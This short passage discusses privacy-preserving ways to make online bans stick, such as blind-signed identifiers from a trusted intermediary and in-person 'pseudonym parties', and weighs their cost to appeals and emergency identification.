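Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to make bans last without revealing names. A trusted intermediary would check who people are and certify only one identifier per person for each service. The intermediary would sign the identifier without seeing it, which Friedman and Resnick compare to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature copies onto the sheet inside. The user could then prove that the identifier is genuine, and the service could ban it without knowing whose it was.

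Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly argued that the problem with online anonymity is that people can discard one identity and get another. They proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee gets one online persona without having to show an identity document.

Either scheme would protect privacy much better than a passport check, but a wrongly banned user couldn't simply open a new account, so the service would need a much better appeals process than most have now. The company also wouldn't know the user's name, which it may need in an emergency. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after learning who the attacker was, and with an anonymous identifier it might not have found the account even then.
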